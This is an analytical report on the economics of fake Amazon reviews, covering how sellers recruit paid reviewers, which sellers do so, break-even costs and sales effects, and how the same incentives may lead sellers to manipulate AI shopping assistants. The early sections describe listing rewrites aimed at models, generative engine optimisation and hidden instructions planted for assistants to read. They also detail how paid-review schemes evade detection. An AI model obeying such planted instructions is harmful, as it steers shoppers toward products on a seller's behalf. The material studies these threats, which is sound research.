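# Seller Incentives to Manipulate AI Shopping Assistants: Evidence from the Economics of Fake Reviews

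## How fake reviews work and what AI shopping assistants read

A fake review is a positive product review that someone posts in exchange for an undisclosed payment from the seller. Sellers on Amazon and other online marketplaces buy fake reviews to raise their products' star ratings and search rankings. They do this openly enough that economists have measured who takes part, what it costs and what it brings in. An AI shopping assistant is a language-model system that recommends products to a shopper or buys them on the shopper's behalf. Assistants read ratings, review texts and product descriptions, largely the same information people read, so a seller who profits from misleading people has a reason to try misleading assistants. The strength of that incentive depends first on what the assistants read and how many purchases pass through them.

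### One purchase, followed twice

Suppose a shopper wants a quiet bedroom humidifier for about $35. If she does the search herself, she types "humidifier" into Amazon, scans the first page of results, opens three or four listings, compares star ratings and review counts, reads a few reviews (including negative ones, if she is careful), and buys one. Sellers can use fake reviews to influence her at several of these steps. Fake reviews raise the average rating and review count she compares, and their text and photos reassure her once she opens the listing. Products with purchased reviews also tend to rise in the search results, so she is more likely to see the humidifier.

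Now suppose she asks an assistant for a quiet bedroom humidifier under $35. It runs a search, reads a dozen listings and perhaps a magazine's ranking and a forum thread, and names one product with two sentences of reasons. Fake reviews can still work here, since the assistant may read the inflated rating. But the seller also has other options. He can rewrite the listing to suit the model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that small edits to a description can win sales in a simulated shop. He can place articles and forum posts where the assistant's search will find them, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Or he can plant a hidden instruction, text meant for the model rather than the shopper, that tells the model what to recommend.

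The shopper may also lose a defence. Someone scrolling through reviews can notice that thirty of them arrived in one fortnight and all praise the packaging. An assistant that receives only "4.6 stars, 212 ratings" has no such clue to work with. (An assistant that reads all 212 reviews could in principle do better than a person, who won't.)

### How a seller buys a fake review

Much of the trade takes place in private Facebook groups, which anyone can find by searching for "Amazon Review". In 2020, about two dozen were active on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each. The seller posts a photo of the humidifier with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after PP" (PayPal), and interested members message the seller privately. Sellers accept only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and a history of reviews, since a review from a brand-new or foreign account looks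 odd.

The seller gives the reviewer search words instead of a link to the product, because a link might alert Amazon's detection software. She types the words into Amazon and scrolls until she recognises the title or the photo. She pays the full price, receives the humidifier and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with pictures. Only then does the seller refund her through PayPal, usually covering the sales tax and PayPal's fee and sometimes adding a few dollars.

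Because the reviewer actually bought the product, Amazon marks her review "Verified Purchase", a label that wary shoppers look for. Her order also adds to the product's sales figures, although the seller earns nothing on it. The seller wants organic sales, meaning sales to real customers.

An incentivised review also starts with a free or discounted product, but the reviewer keeps the benefit whatever rating she gives, and she normally discloses the arrangement. In the Facebook groups, the reviewer gets her refund only after posting five stars, so if she gives a leaking humidifier two stars, she pays for it herself. Incentivised reviews may well be slightly too positive, because people are polite about gifts, but readers can allow for that because they know about the gift. An assistant can allow for it only if it reads the disclosure. If it receives only the average rating, it can't distinguish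 honest, incentivised and fake reviews.

### What the assistants draw on

Some retailers run their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, both of which Samaa TV named in its coverage of Black Friday 2025. Each works inside one shop and draws mainly on that shop's catalogue, including titles, descriptions, prices, stock, star ratings and the text of reviews. It can summarise the reviews in a line such as "buyers find it quiet". The material Rufus draws on therefore includes any fake reviews that Amazon has failed to catch.

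General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are not tied to a particular store. They can use product feeds, which are files where a store lists its goods, prices and stock in fixed fields, and they can search the open web, including manufacturers' pages, "best humidifier" articles and forum posts. Some can also open a store's own pages, if the store lets them. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes a "Walmart Agent Gateway" through which customers can find deals with Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. But Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so a fake review on Amazon may reach a general assistant only indirectly, for example through an article that ranks humidifiers by their Amazon stars.

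How an agent checks out hints at what it sees. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks Black Friday and Cyber Monday orders across the fraud-prevention firm's merchants, divides agents into two kinds. ChatGPT's and Google's checkouts use commerce protocols, in which the store gives the agent a structured checkout. Muse, xAI's Grok and a few others use the store's ordinary pages, filling the cart and typing in the address as a customer would. Agents placed 15% of their orders through ordinary pages in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80% in the week of 23 November, after Muse arrived. An agent may find a product by one route and check out by another, but one that works through a store's pages can see much the same stars, badges and sponsored slots as a person does.

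Finally, a model's training can leave it favouring some products before it reads their listings. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES, gave AI models a page of eight real Amazon listings and asked each model to choose one for a typical person. When the listings were for fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones. All three saw the same listings, so the difference must come from the models, whether from what they had learned about brands or from how they weighed price against star ratings. Sellers have much less influence over training than over a listing, which they can edit in an afternoon.

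### Advice and delegated purchase

An assistant can advise a shopper who then buys the product, or it can act as an AI shopper and make the choice itself. Current products mix the two roles. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse can search for products and prepare a purchase for the user's approval, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets eligible users pay through an agent. People seem to like having AI help while they keep the final decision. *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows* (Jarboe, 2026) cites a Samsung Ads survey of 1,000 holiday shoppers in which most wanted to review AI-assisted purchases.

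Shoppers usually make the final decision about what an AI assistant recommends, and they often reject it. In *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, published by Scripps News in November, Broderick (2026) reported that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from unspecified "new research" whose origin is unclear. A rejection rate is also a poor measure of an assistant's influence. If an assistant offers five humidifiers and the shopper buys one, she has rejected 80% of its suggestions, but the assistant chose her entire shortlist. And if shoppers do accept four in ten suggestions, few advertisements can match that rate.

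Sellers need somewhat different tricks depending on whether an AI assistant only recommends a product or also buys it. A shopper who follows a recommendation to the product page sees the stars and reviews there, which can also influence her decision. If the assistant completes the order alone, the seller has to persuade only the assistant.

### How much shopping passes through assistants

A chatbot's number of users is a poor guide to how many people shop with it. Muse accounted for 53% of the orders that agents placed on Forter's network in the last full week of November, Grok for 19% and ChatGPT's protocol checkout for 18%, even though Muse was less than three months old and ChatGPT has a huge established following.

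Surveys that ask directly about shopping give very different figures for AI use. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua describes, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping, up from 49% in 2025, and 17% planned to use them to compare prices or deals. YouGov found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday (KPRC AM 950, *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping*, 2026), while a survey by the company Impact put the figure at 69% of US consumers (EMARKETER, *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI*, 2026). More than half of shoppers used AI on Black Friday, according to Manic (*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, 2026). In July, outside the holiday season, 48% of online shoppers used AI before buying (PYMNTS, *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, 2026).

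Some of this spread comes from who was surveyed, since "Americans" includes many people who hardly shop online. The wording probably matters more. "Holiday shopping" brings presents to mind, and 37% of the people who told Bank of America they would not use AI said it takes away the personal side of giving. The same people might happily ask a chatbot about a vacuum cleaner for themselves. Bank of America asked its question the same way in both years, so the drop in enthusiasm is harder to dismiss than the low level. But the answers describe intentions, and the bank has no data on whether people are using AI less.

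These percentages count someone who consults an assistant once in December the same as a regular user, so they don't measure a share of purchases either. The assistant-mediated share, which is the fraction of a product's sales in which an AI assistant made or shaped the choice, matters more to a seller. Companies publish three kinds of figures relevant to it.

- **Clicks.** Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites through links from AI services rose 91% in a year. That growth rate does not reveal how large the traffic is. Counting clicks also misses conversations with an assistant inside a store, and it misses the shopper who reads an answer and then goes to the store by herself.
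- **Orders that an agent places.** Manic puts these at about one in 6,150 on Black Friday, or 0.016%. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese commentary that leans on Forter's data, has 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value.
- **Sales that AI influenced.** Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of worldwide online sales in Cyber Week, or 21%, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026).

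The two counts of agents' orders differ by a factor of 25. This may be because Amazon blocks outside agents, which would make their share of all online orders far smaller than their share at merchants that allow them. Huxiu's two figures are also inconsistent with Forter's average order values. Agent orders on Forter's network averaged $218 this season, against $98 for direct purchases, so 0.4% of orders would make up about 0.9% of value, not 0.2%. At least one of the figures must come from a different base. Either way, fully delegated purchases were well below 1% of the total, even after growing 197-fold in a year on Forter's network.

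Salesforce's 21%, by contrast, is too high. Forter describes AI-influenced sales as purchases in which AI played any part, which could include those prompted by a store's ordinary "you may also like" panel. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) falls between the extremes, projecting that AI-driven commerce will make up roughly 3% of US online sales this year, a little under $50 billion, and 15% by 2030.

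The best published starting estimate for the share of purchases that AI assistants shape is probably 3%, though it may well be low because retailers struggle to connect AI visits to sales. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that a shopper may compare products through an agent and then buy elsewhere. A rough check gives a similar order of magnitude. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. If an assistant shaped a quarter of what those people bought, which is a plausible guess, the share would be 5%. If it shaped everything they bought, the share would be 20%, which looks like a ceiling.

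The share surely varies by product too. Only 26% of the orders agents placed on Forter's network were under $50, so the maker of a $250 appliance has more reason to care about assistants than the maker of a phone case.

### Selection share, margin and causal effect

Selection share is how often an AI shopper picks a product from a given set of alternatives. If it chose at random among eight products, each would have a 12.5% share. Allouah and colleagues treat selection share as a stand-in for market share if every shopper delegated to an assistant, which is not yet the case. If 3% of purchases go through assistants, a seller who raises a product's selection share by ten percentage points gains about 0.3 percentage points of the whole market, and less if shoppers overrule the assistant.

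Margin is the price minus the costs that come with each unit sold. If a $35 humidifier costs the seller $25 to make, ship and sell through Amazon, the margin is $10, so one more organic sale is worth $10 to the seller.

The causal effect of something is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Adobe found that visitors who came from AI services on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. This doesn't show that the AI made them buy, because people who have already discussed a purchase with a chatbot may be closer to buying. The effect of fake reviews is hard to measure for a similar reason. Sellers tend to start buying them after some weeks of falling sales, and part of any recovery might have happened anyway.

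Allouah and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising. For each type of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. A product's rating in any version is therefore unrelated to its quality, so if the model picks the product more often when its rating is higher, the rating is the reason. Nobody outside Amazon can randomise the ratings on its site, so economists studying fake reviews there have had to rely on events they didn't control. The most useful of these was a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's own policy.

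## Which sellers buy fake reviews, and when

Good fake reviews look like honest ones, so reading reviews isn't enough to identify the sellers who buy fakes. Economists have instead compared a website where fake reviews are easy to post with one where they are hard to post, relied on a website's own fraud filter, and joined the groups where sellers buy reviews. Their studies agree much more on which sellers buy fake reviews than on how many do.

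### Finding the buyers

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared the travel sites TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor after ticking a box to say they had no connection with it. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A hotelier who wanted to fake an Expedia review therefore had to pay for a room by credit card, which left a name on record. Any fake reviews by hotels should therefore appear mostly on TripAdvisor.

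A plain comparison of the two sites would mislead, though, because they attract different people. In October 2011 the researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest US cities. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. That gap of ten percentage points may only mean that TripAdvisor's users are harder to please. So Mayzlin and colleagues calculated the gap for each hotel:

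gap = share of low-star reviews on TripAdvisor − share of low-star reviews on Expedia

They then tested whether the gap in low-star reviews was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more reason to cheat, allowing for each hotel's class, age, location and city. Fussy users should widen that gap for all hotels, but fraud should widen it only where neighbours stand to gain. They ran the same test on five-star reviews, using the hotel's own reasons to cheat.

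In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. Yelp's algorithm filters out suspicious reviews, and they used these as a proxy for fraud. The algorithm may make mistakes. If it flags reviews of obscure restaurants too readily, for example, those restaurants will look more dishonest than they are. Luca and Zervas support their assumption with evidence and a second data set, but the proxy is still weaker evidence than directly observing sellers buy fake reviews.

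*The Market for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (draft 2021, published 2022), uses direct observations of sellers seeking fake reviews in Facebook groups. Every week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants visited the groups and picked products from the posts more or less at random. They used each seller's search words to find the product on Amazon, and noted when the seller first and last advertised for reviewers. The resulting sample had about 1,500 products whose sellers were certainly trying to buy fake reviews. The researchers tracked these products' ratings, prices and sales ranks, and compared them with about 200,000 other products from the same pages of search results.

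### Unknown brands and small owners

Hardly any of the Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands. Nearly all the products came from third-party sellers, and a typical seller had about eight products. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products belonged to sellers in China, mostly around Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Famous brands may buy reviews through more private channels that research assistants can't observe.

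Still, famous brands have good reasons not to buy fake reviews. Shoppers who already trust a brand have less need of reviews, and Hollenbeck found in earlier work that reviews matter more to small independent firms than to brand-name ones. A large firm also has more to lose if it is caught. Archon Hospitality, for example, owned 41 of the hotels in the TripAdvisor study, under several brand names. A fake review helps only the hotel it praises, but if TripAdvisor exposes the owner, all 41 hotels may suffer. After an executive solicited positive reviews for the Clare Inn in Ireland, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group, even though the hotels didn't share a brand.

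The hotel data fit this account. Mayzlin and colleagues found that independent hotels had a relatively higher share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than chain hotels, by 2.4 percentage points. Hotels whose owner had many properties had a relatively lower share, by 3.1 points. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars. For a hotel with that many reviews, the estimates imply about seven more fake positive reviews at an independent hotel with a small owner than at a chain hotel with a large one.

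The study can't rule out that TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The ownership result is harder to explain by differences in taste, because guests can see a hotel's brand, such as Fairfield Inn, but can hardly ever tell how many hotels its owner has.

Restaurants show much the same pattern. Luca and Zervas found that filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings, or had more close competitors. Competition raises the return on a fake review, since a diner choosing between two similar restaurants may pick the one rated half a star higher.

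Returns from fake reviews also differ between sellers on Amazon. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) modeled demand using the same sample of roughly 1,500 products whose sellers bought fake reviews, along with their close competitors. They estimated that fake reviews tend to bring in more money for these products than they would for honest sellers' products. Some sellers may therefore be honest partly because cheating would not earn them much.

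### Decent ratings and a few months on sale

In the Amazon data, the typical product whose seller buys fake reviews is neither a new product with no reviews nor a bad product with terrible ones. The figures below describe each product at the time of its first known Facebook post.

| | Products recruiting fake reviewers | Products on the same search pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean star rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |
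| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Mean number of reviews | 183 | 451 |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |
| Mean price | $33 | $45 |
| Median age | 156 days | 466 days |

Of the products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers, 14% had fewer than four stars, compared with 19.5% of their rivals. The products came from many categories, most often beauty, health and home goods. The most common single item, humidifiers, made up about 1% of the sample. Expensive products were rare, probably because the seller has to refund the reviewer's purchase.

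These good ratings seem to conflict with the Yelp study, in which suspicious reviews were concentrated among restaurants with low ratings. One explanation is that some of the Amazon ratings were already false. If the research assistants missed a seller's first campaign, the product would enter the sample with its rating already inflated. Another is that 4.4 stars isn't much of an advantage where the average is 4.2. A humidifier with 4.4 stars from 45 people may still look riskier than one with 4.3 stars from 2,000. The data don't show how much each explanation contributes, so it is risky to conclude that products that buy fake reviews have good ratings.

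The evidence on age is clearer. Only about 8% of the products had no reviews when their sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. Of the 1,500 products, 17 started in their first week on Amazon and 94 in their first month. Few sellers, then, seem to have been using fake reviews to solve the cold-start problem, in which a new product can't attract buyers without reviews or get reviews without buyers. That use would be fairly forgivable if the product was good.

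A week is a small part of any product's life, so these counts are easier to compare per day of product age. A quarter of the products with a known age, about 326, were younger than 77 days at the first post. Of these, 94 were in their first month, or about three for each day of age. The other 230 or so were between 30 and 77 days old, or nearly five per day. From five months to nearly ten, the rate was about two and a half per day. Sellers seem most likely to turn to the groups once a product has been on sale for between one and five months, long enough for them to know how it is doing.

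Theorists have disagreed about whether high-quality or low-quality sellers buy more fake reviews. In Dellarocas's 2006 model, high-quality sellers buy the most if each extra bit of rating adds more to demand than the last, while in Mayzlin's model from the same year, low-quality sellers do. The Amazon evidence favours Mayzlin's model. In the version of the study that opens He's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, the share of one-star reviews rose by 70% after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, especially for newer products and those with few reviews. The one-star reviewers complained mainly about quality.

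Part of that increase could be arithmetic, because paid five-star reviews lower the share of complaints while a campaign lasts. But the products' average ratings also ended up lower than when the campaign began, which is probably due to buyers' disappointment, since arithmetic can't explain it. Someone who buys a mediocre humidifier expecting an excellent one is likely to rate it lower than someone who expected little.

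### After sales begin to slip

Amazon gives each product a sales rank, in which a higher number means lower sales. For the average product in the sample, the rank worsened from eight weeks to three weeks before the seller's first known post. According to He and colleagues, this means that sellers tend to promote products whose sales are falling. Weekly star ratings began to rise about two weeks before the first post, so some campaigns must have started before the research assistants noticed them. Sellers may therefore have decided to buy reviews very soon after sales slumped.

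A slump in sales is a plausible trigger for buying fake reviews, because the seller has already paid for his stock and wants to get back to the better sales of a recent week. Sellers also tend to try several remedies at once. Around the first post, average prices fell and the use of sponsored listings (paid places in the search results) increased, so sellers apparently use fake reviews alongside advertising.

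The evidence on falling sales is limited because it covers only sellers who bought reviews, so it doesn't show how many others had the same slump and bought nothing. The sample also extends into the spring of 2020, when the pandemic made online sales unusual. But Luca and Zervas's finding about restaurants with low ratings also suggests that businesses turn to fake reviews when they have a problem to fix.

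Most campaigns were short. The median time from first post to last was six days, while the mean was 23 days because some sellers kept posting for more than a month. Six days may overestimate the length of a typical campaign, because the research assistants picked from whatever posts they found in the groups, and they were more likely to come across a seller who posted for weeks than one who posted once. Missed posts would bias the estimate downward. A short campaign makes sense if a product with 45 reviews needs only a few dozen more to look established, since each additional review costs the seller another refund.

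### Attacks on rivals

A seller can also hurt a competitor by posting fake negative reviews, and hoteliers seem to do so. Mayzlin and colleagues found that the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia in the share of one- and two-star reviews was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. For hotels next to an independent hotel with a small owner, the gap was 4.7 points wider than for hotels with no neighbour. For an average hotel with 120 reviews, that comes to about six extra fake negative reviews, on top of the usual 30 with one or two stars. The gap was 2.5 points narrower when at least one neighbour had a large owner than when all the neighbours had small owners.

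The effect of neighbours' ownership on a hotel's low-star gap is probably the most convincing result in the study. Without fraud, TripAdvisor's users, but not Expedia's, would have to dislike a Fairfield Inn because the owner of the Days Inn next door runs it himself. A hotel's own ownership did not clearly affect its low-star gap, nor did its neighbours' ownership clearly affect its five-star gap. Fraud would produce this combination, since hoteliers have no reason to criticise their own hotels or praise their competitors.

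A seller on Amazon has less to gain from buying bad reviews of rivals than a hotelier on TripAdvisor does from posting them. When a seller buys a five-star review for his own $35 humidifier, he refunds the reviewer, but he has already received most of the $35 through Amazon. When he buys a one-star review of a rival's humidifier, the $35 goes to the rival, who earns a margin on it and gains a sale. The attacker also gets only a small share of the customers the rival loses. If the rival loses ten sales and those customers spread evenly over ten other humidifiers, the attacker gains one sale, and a $10 margin falls far short of his costs. A hotelier on TripAdvisor pays nothing to post, and if there are only two hotels by the motorway exit, he can hope for most of the guests his neighbour loses.

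For these reasons, He and colleagues consider fake negative reviews unlikely on Amazon. They infer this from the costs of posting such reviews and did not count any. Their research assistants recorded products whose sellers wanted five-star reviews, so the sample would not have captured fake negative reviews of a rival's product. Some Amazon reviews also don't require a purchase. About one in twenty reviews of the sampled products lacked the "Verified Purchase" label, and a seller could presumably post such reviews of a rival's product for free, though they would be less convincing.

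A seller's incentive to drive customers away from a rival also depends on whether their products are substitutes or complements. Two hotels on the same street are substitutes because a traveller needs only one bed. But an enthusiast often buys both of two books on the same subject, so the books may be complements, and an author who drives readers away from a rival's book may lose those readers too.

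### How common fake reviews are

Published estimates of the share of reviews that are fake measure such different things that a figure is almost meaningless without a description of the method.

*Fake It Till You Make It* reports that Yelp's algorithm filtered roughly 16% of the restaurant reviews in its data. That figure covers all restaurants, including honest ones. It overestimates the share of reviews that are fake if the filter catches many sincere but clumsy reviewers, and underestimates it if many skilled fakers get past the filter. The TripAdvisor study can't provide a comparable figure because its method detects only the difference in faking between hotels with more and less reason to cheat. It would miss fake reviews that every hotel bought in equal numbers.

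For Amazon, Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, a presentation to the US Federal Trade Commission, looked only at products that buy fake reviews. On those, an average of 54% of reviews were fake, with a median of 58%. They reached this in three steps:

1. They used a model that predicts which products buy fake reviews from the network of reviewers the products share. In earlier tests it classified about 86% of products correctly.
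2. They labelled people as fake reviewers if they had given five stars to several of the suspect products.
3. They counted every five-star review of a suspect product by one of those people as fake.

The procedure misses reviewers who took only one refund, and it wrongly includes honest reviewers who like cheap gadgets and are easily satisfied. But the result is believable because Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the Facebook sample.

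Gandhi and Hollenbeck also estimate that up to 4.5 million products a year are involved, though they call the calculation crude. It seems to be based on the volume of recruiting posts. About 23 active groups with 568 posts a day each produce some 4.8 million posts a year, so the estimate can be right only if nearly every post is for a different product. But sellers advertise the same product repeatedly and in several groups. If each product were posted once a day for 23 days, the average campaign length, the same volume would represent about 200,000 products. That is also a guess, but it shows how much the estimate depends on repeat posting. Neither number includes products whose sellers recruit outside Facebook.

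In a later version of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) measured how common Amazon shoppers believe fake reviews are, paying them for accurate answers. In the earlier version, Gandhi and colleagues found that shoppers have a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are but are poor at telling which products have them. Their estimates of harm still rely on the products from the Facebook groups of 2019 and 2020.

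None of these figures measures Amazon in 2026, but the trade in fake reviews has survived. *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), says that sellers still solicit five-star Amazon reviews through Facebook, and that specialised websites coordinate people or bots to write them. It also mentions reports of professional practices in Canada paying for Google reviews. Like independent hotels, such firms depend heavily on their local reputation.

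### Who is likely to target assistants first

If sellers approach AI shopping assistants as they approached reviews, the first to manipulate the assistants will be small third-party sellers with no brand to protect. Their products will have many close substitutes, respectable ratings and a few months on the market, and their sales will have started to fall. Well-known brands are likely to avoid tactics that would embarrass them if exposed, such as hidden instructions, but they will probably rewrite their listings for the models as much as other sellers do, because that can pass for ordinary marketing.

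This prediction is based on older behaviour, and the economics of assistants should change it in some respects, including the price of the products involved. Three quarters of the products in the Facebook sample cost $35 or less, whereas shoppers have so far used agents mostly for more expensive goods. The earliest serious attempts to manipulate assistants are therefore more likely to come from sellers at the expensive end of the same market, such as unknown makers of cordless vacuum cleaners, who were already recruiting reviewers in 2020.

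The timing of manipulation should change as well. Buying reviews is slow and costs a refund each time, so a seller has reason to wait until a product is doing badly. Rewriting a description is quick and almost free, so sellers will probably do it on the day they launch a product and leave the text up until someone makes them remove it.

Attacks on rivals may also become more common than they have been on Amazon. People can write forum posts and "best humidifier" articles without buying the product, so a general assistant that reads the open web is vulnerable in the way TripAdvisor was. When an assistant names only one product, discrediting that product may give the whole sale to the second choice, so sellers who usually come second should be the most tempted to try. A store's own assistant should face far fewer of these attacks because it reads mostly verified reviews.

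## What a fake review costs and what it earns

A fake review costs sellers less than the refund they pay, because Amazon has already passed most of the purchase price on to them. He et al. calculated the full cost and divided it by the profit on an ordinary sale to get the break-even sales, the number of extra organic sales needed to pay for one fake review.

### The break-even formula

Call the product's list price P. The reviewer pays P plus sales tax at a rate τ. The seller later refunds both through PayPal and covers PayPal's fee, F, so he sends her:

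P(1 + τ + F)

Amazon keeps a share c of the price and pays the seller the rest, P(1 − c). Subtracting that from the refund leaves him P(τ + F + c) out of pocket. He has also given away a product that cost money to make. If λ is his gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, then making the product cost him P(1 − λ). Altogether:

cost of one fake review = P(1 − λ + τ + F + c)

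Any cash commission for the reviewer comes on top. An organic sale earns the seller the price minus the production cost and Amazon's cut:

profit on one organic sale = P(λ − c)

Dividing the cost by the profit gives:

break-even sales = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

He and colleagues set τ at 6.56%, an average of US state and local sales taxes, and F at 2.9%. Amazon's cut is nearly always 8% or 15%, depending on the category, and they used 8%. In their example, two products each sell for $25. The flimsy one costs $15 to make, and the solid one costs $20.

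| | Flimsy product | Solid product |
|---|---|---|
| Seller refunds the reviewer | $27.37 | $27.37 |
| Seller receives from Amazon | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| Net cash loss | $4.37 | $4.37 |
| Production cost | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one organic sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Break-even sales | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The solid product's extra $5 of production cost makes each review about a quarter more expensive. It also cuts the profit on each organic sale from $8 to $3, which has a larger effect. In a category where Amazon takes 15%, the flimsy product would need 3.4 extra sales per review and the solid one about 21.

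Fake reviews therefore suit goods that are cheap to make relative to their price. If cheap production means poor quality, as in this example, sellers of worse products earn more from each extra sale. But a seller may also have a high margin because he runs a better factory or has designed something people will pay more for.

The number of sales needed to break even doesn't depend on price. A fake review of a $250 appliance with a 40% margin costs ten times as much as one for the flimsy product, but each organic sale also earns ten times as much, so the appliance needs 2.4 sales too. The refund alone therefore doesn't explain why expensive products were rare in the Facebook groups. Perhaps they sell too few units to make the extra sales easily, or their sellers don't want to risk nearly $6,000 on 30 reviews. Price does matter when the seller adds a cash commission. About 15% of the products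 came with one, averaging $6.24. That would raise the flimsy product's break-even from 2.4 sales to 3.2 but would barely affect the appliance's.

According to He and colleagues, cheap Chinese imports often have such large margins that roughly one extra sale pays for a review. At an 8% cut, that requires a gross margin of about 63%, so a $25 product would have to cost little more than $9 to make. He and colleagues had no data on production costs, but Gandhi and colleagues provide some support by estimating how strongly shoppers respond to the prices of the same products. The revenues and profits in their simulations imply that sellers who buy fake reviews keep about 65 cents of every dollar of sales, which would put the break-even point at one sale or slightly less. This margin comes from a model of demand, though, and sellers' own accounts might show a lower one.

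### Sales during and after a campaign

The formula gives the number of sales a review has to bring in. To see what happened in practice, He and colleagues followed products from eight weeks before the seller's first known Facebook post to four weeks after it. They compared the changes with those in 2,714 competing products whose sellers they never saw recruiting reviewers. The table gives their logarithmic estimates as percentages.

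| Change after the first post | First two weeks | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the week's new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (not statistically clear) |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank (lower means more sales) | −23% | −22% |
| Position in search results (lower is better) | −34% | −35% |
| Use of sponsored listings | +4.4 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
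| Price | −1.3% | −1.6% |

The rise in ratings was small and brief, partly because these products already had good ratings. The improvement in search position was larger and lasted longer. A product in 90th place would have moved up to about 60th, where more shoppers would see it, whether or not they cared about its rating.

New products gained the most in sales. He and colleagues looked separately at products that had been on Amazon for four months or less and had no more than eight reviews, about a tenth of the sample. These products' sales rank improved by about 40% in the first two weeks, against 21% for the rest. Their ratings didn't rise, because 83% of the products already had five stars, usually from a handful of reviews. The few sellers who use fake reviews to launch a product therefore seem to get a good return at first.

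Results also varied by product. In He and colleagues' 2021 draft, sales rank improved most for insect repellents and hair-removal products, and least for fashion, mobile phones, smartwatches and power banks. Products below the median price had larger and longer-lasting gains in ratings and search position than more expensive ones, but their gains in sales were no larger.

Average unit sales rose from about 16 a week to about 20. Amazon doesn't publish unit sales, so research assistants worked them out from stock levels. Every two days, they added units of a product to a shopping cart until Amazon showed how many were left. The method works only for stocks below 1,000 units, and it gave figures for 683 products. The assistants couldn't do this before they had found a product on Facebook, so the figure of 16 is an estimate from sales rank.

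Estimating sales from rank can give poor predictions. *The Challenges of Using Ranks to Estimate Sales* found that, for books, the logarithm of sales falls along a curve as the logarithm of rank rises, rather than along the straight line researchers often assume. He and colleagues found that their own model closely fit the products with known stock levels, so the figure of 16 is probably not far off, but it is less certain than it looks.

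More seriously, the increase of four units a week includes the paid reviewers' own purchases. Before the campaigns, products averaged between five and six reviews a week. A 56% increase adds about three, and the raw averages, which nearly doubled, suggest about five. If most of the extra reviews were fake and each fake reviewer bought one unit, those purchases could account for most or even all of the four extra units. The numbers needn't match week by week, because reviews appear some days after the purchase and the averages come from somewhat different sets of products. Still, the increase from 16 to 20 units doesn't prove that sellers gained any organic sales.

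Sales peaked in the week of the last known Facebook recruiting post and then declined. From the third week after that post, the average sales rank was about 9% worse than in the four weeks before it. Most campaigns lasted less than two weeks, so those four weeks often included time before the campaign began, and the fall from the peak was probably larger.

Search position held, and even improved slightly further, for at least two months. Since the products were as visible as before, He and colleagues attribute the lost sales to falling ratings and a growing number of one-star reviews. On average, a few fake reviews did not start a lasting cycle of real sales and real praise.

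### Amazon's purge of March 2020

These before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews, because sellers tend to start recruiting reviewers when sales are falling, and to cut prices and advertise more at the same time.

Amazon inadvertently created a test in mid-March 2020, when for about two weeks it deleted reviews at many times its normal rate and without its normal delay. Sellers who started recruiting just before or during this purge had wanted fake reviews as much as the other sellers in the groups, but ended up with few. Their products show roughly how the other sellers' products would have done without fake reviews.

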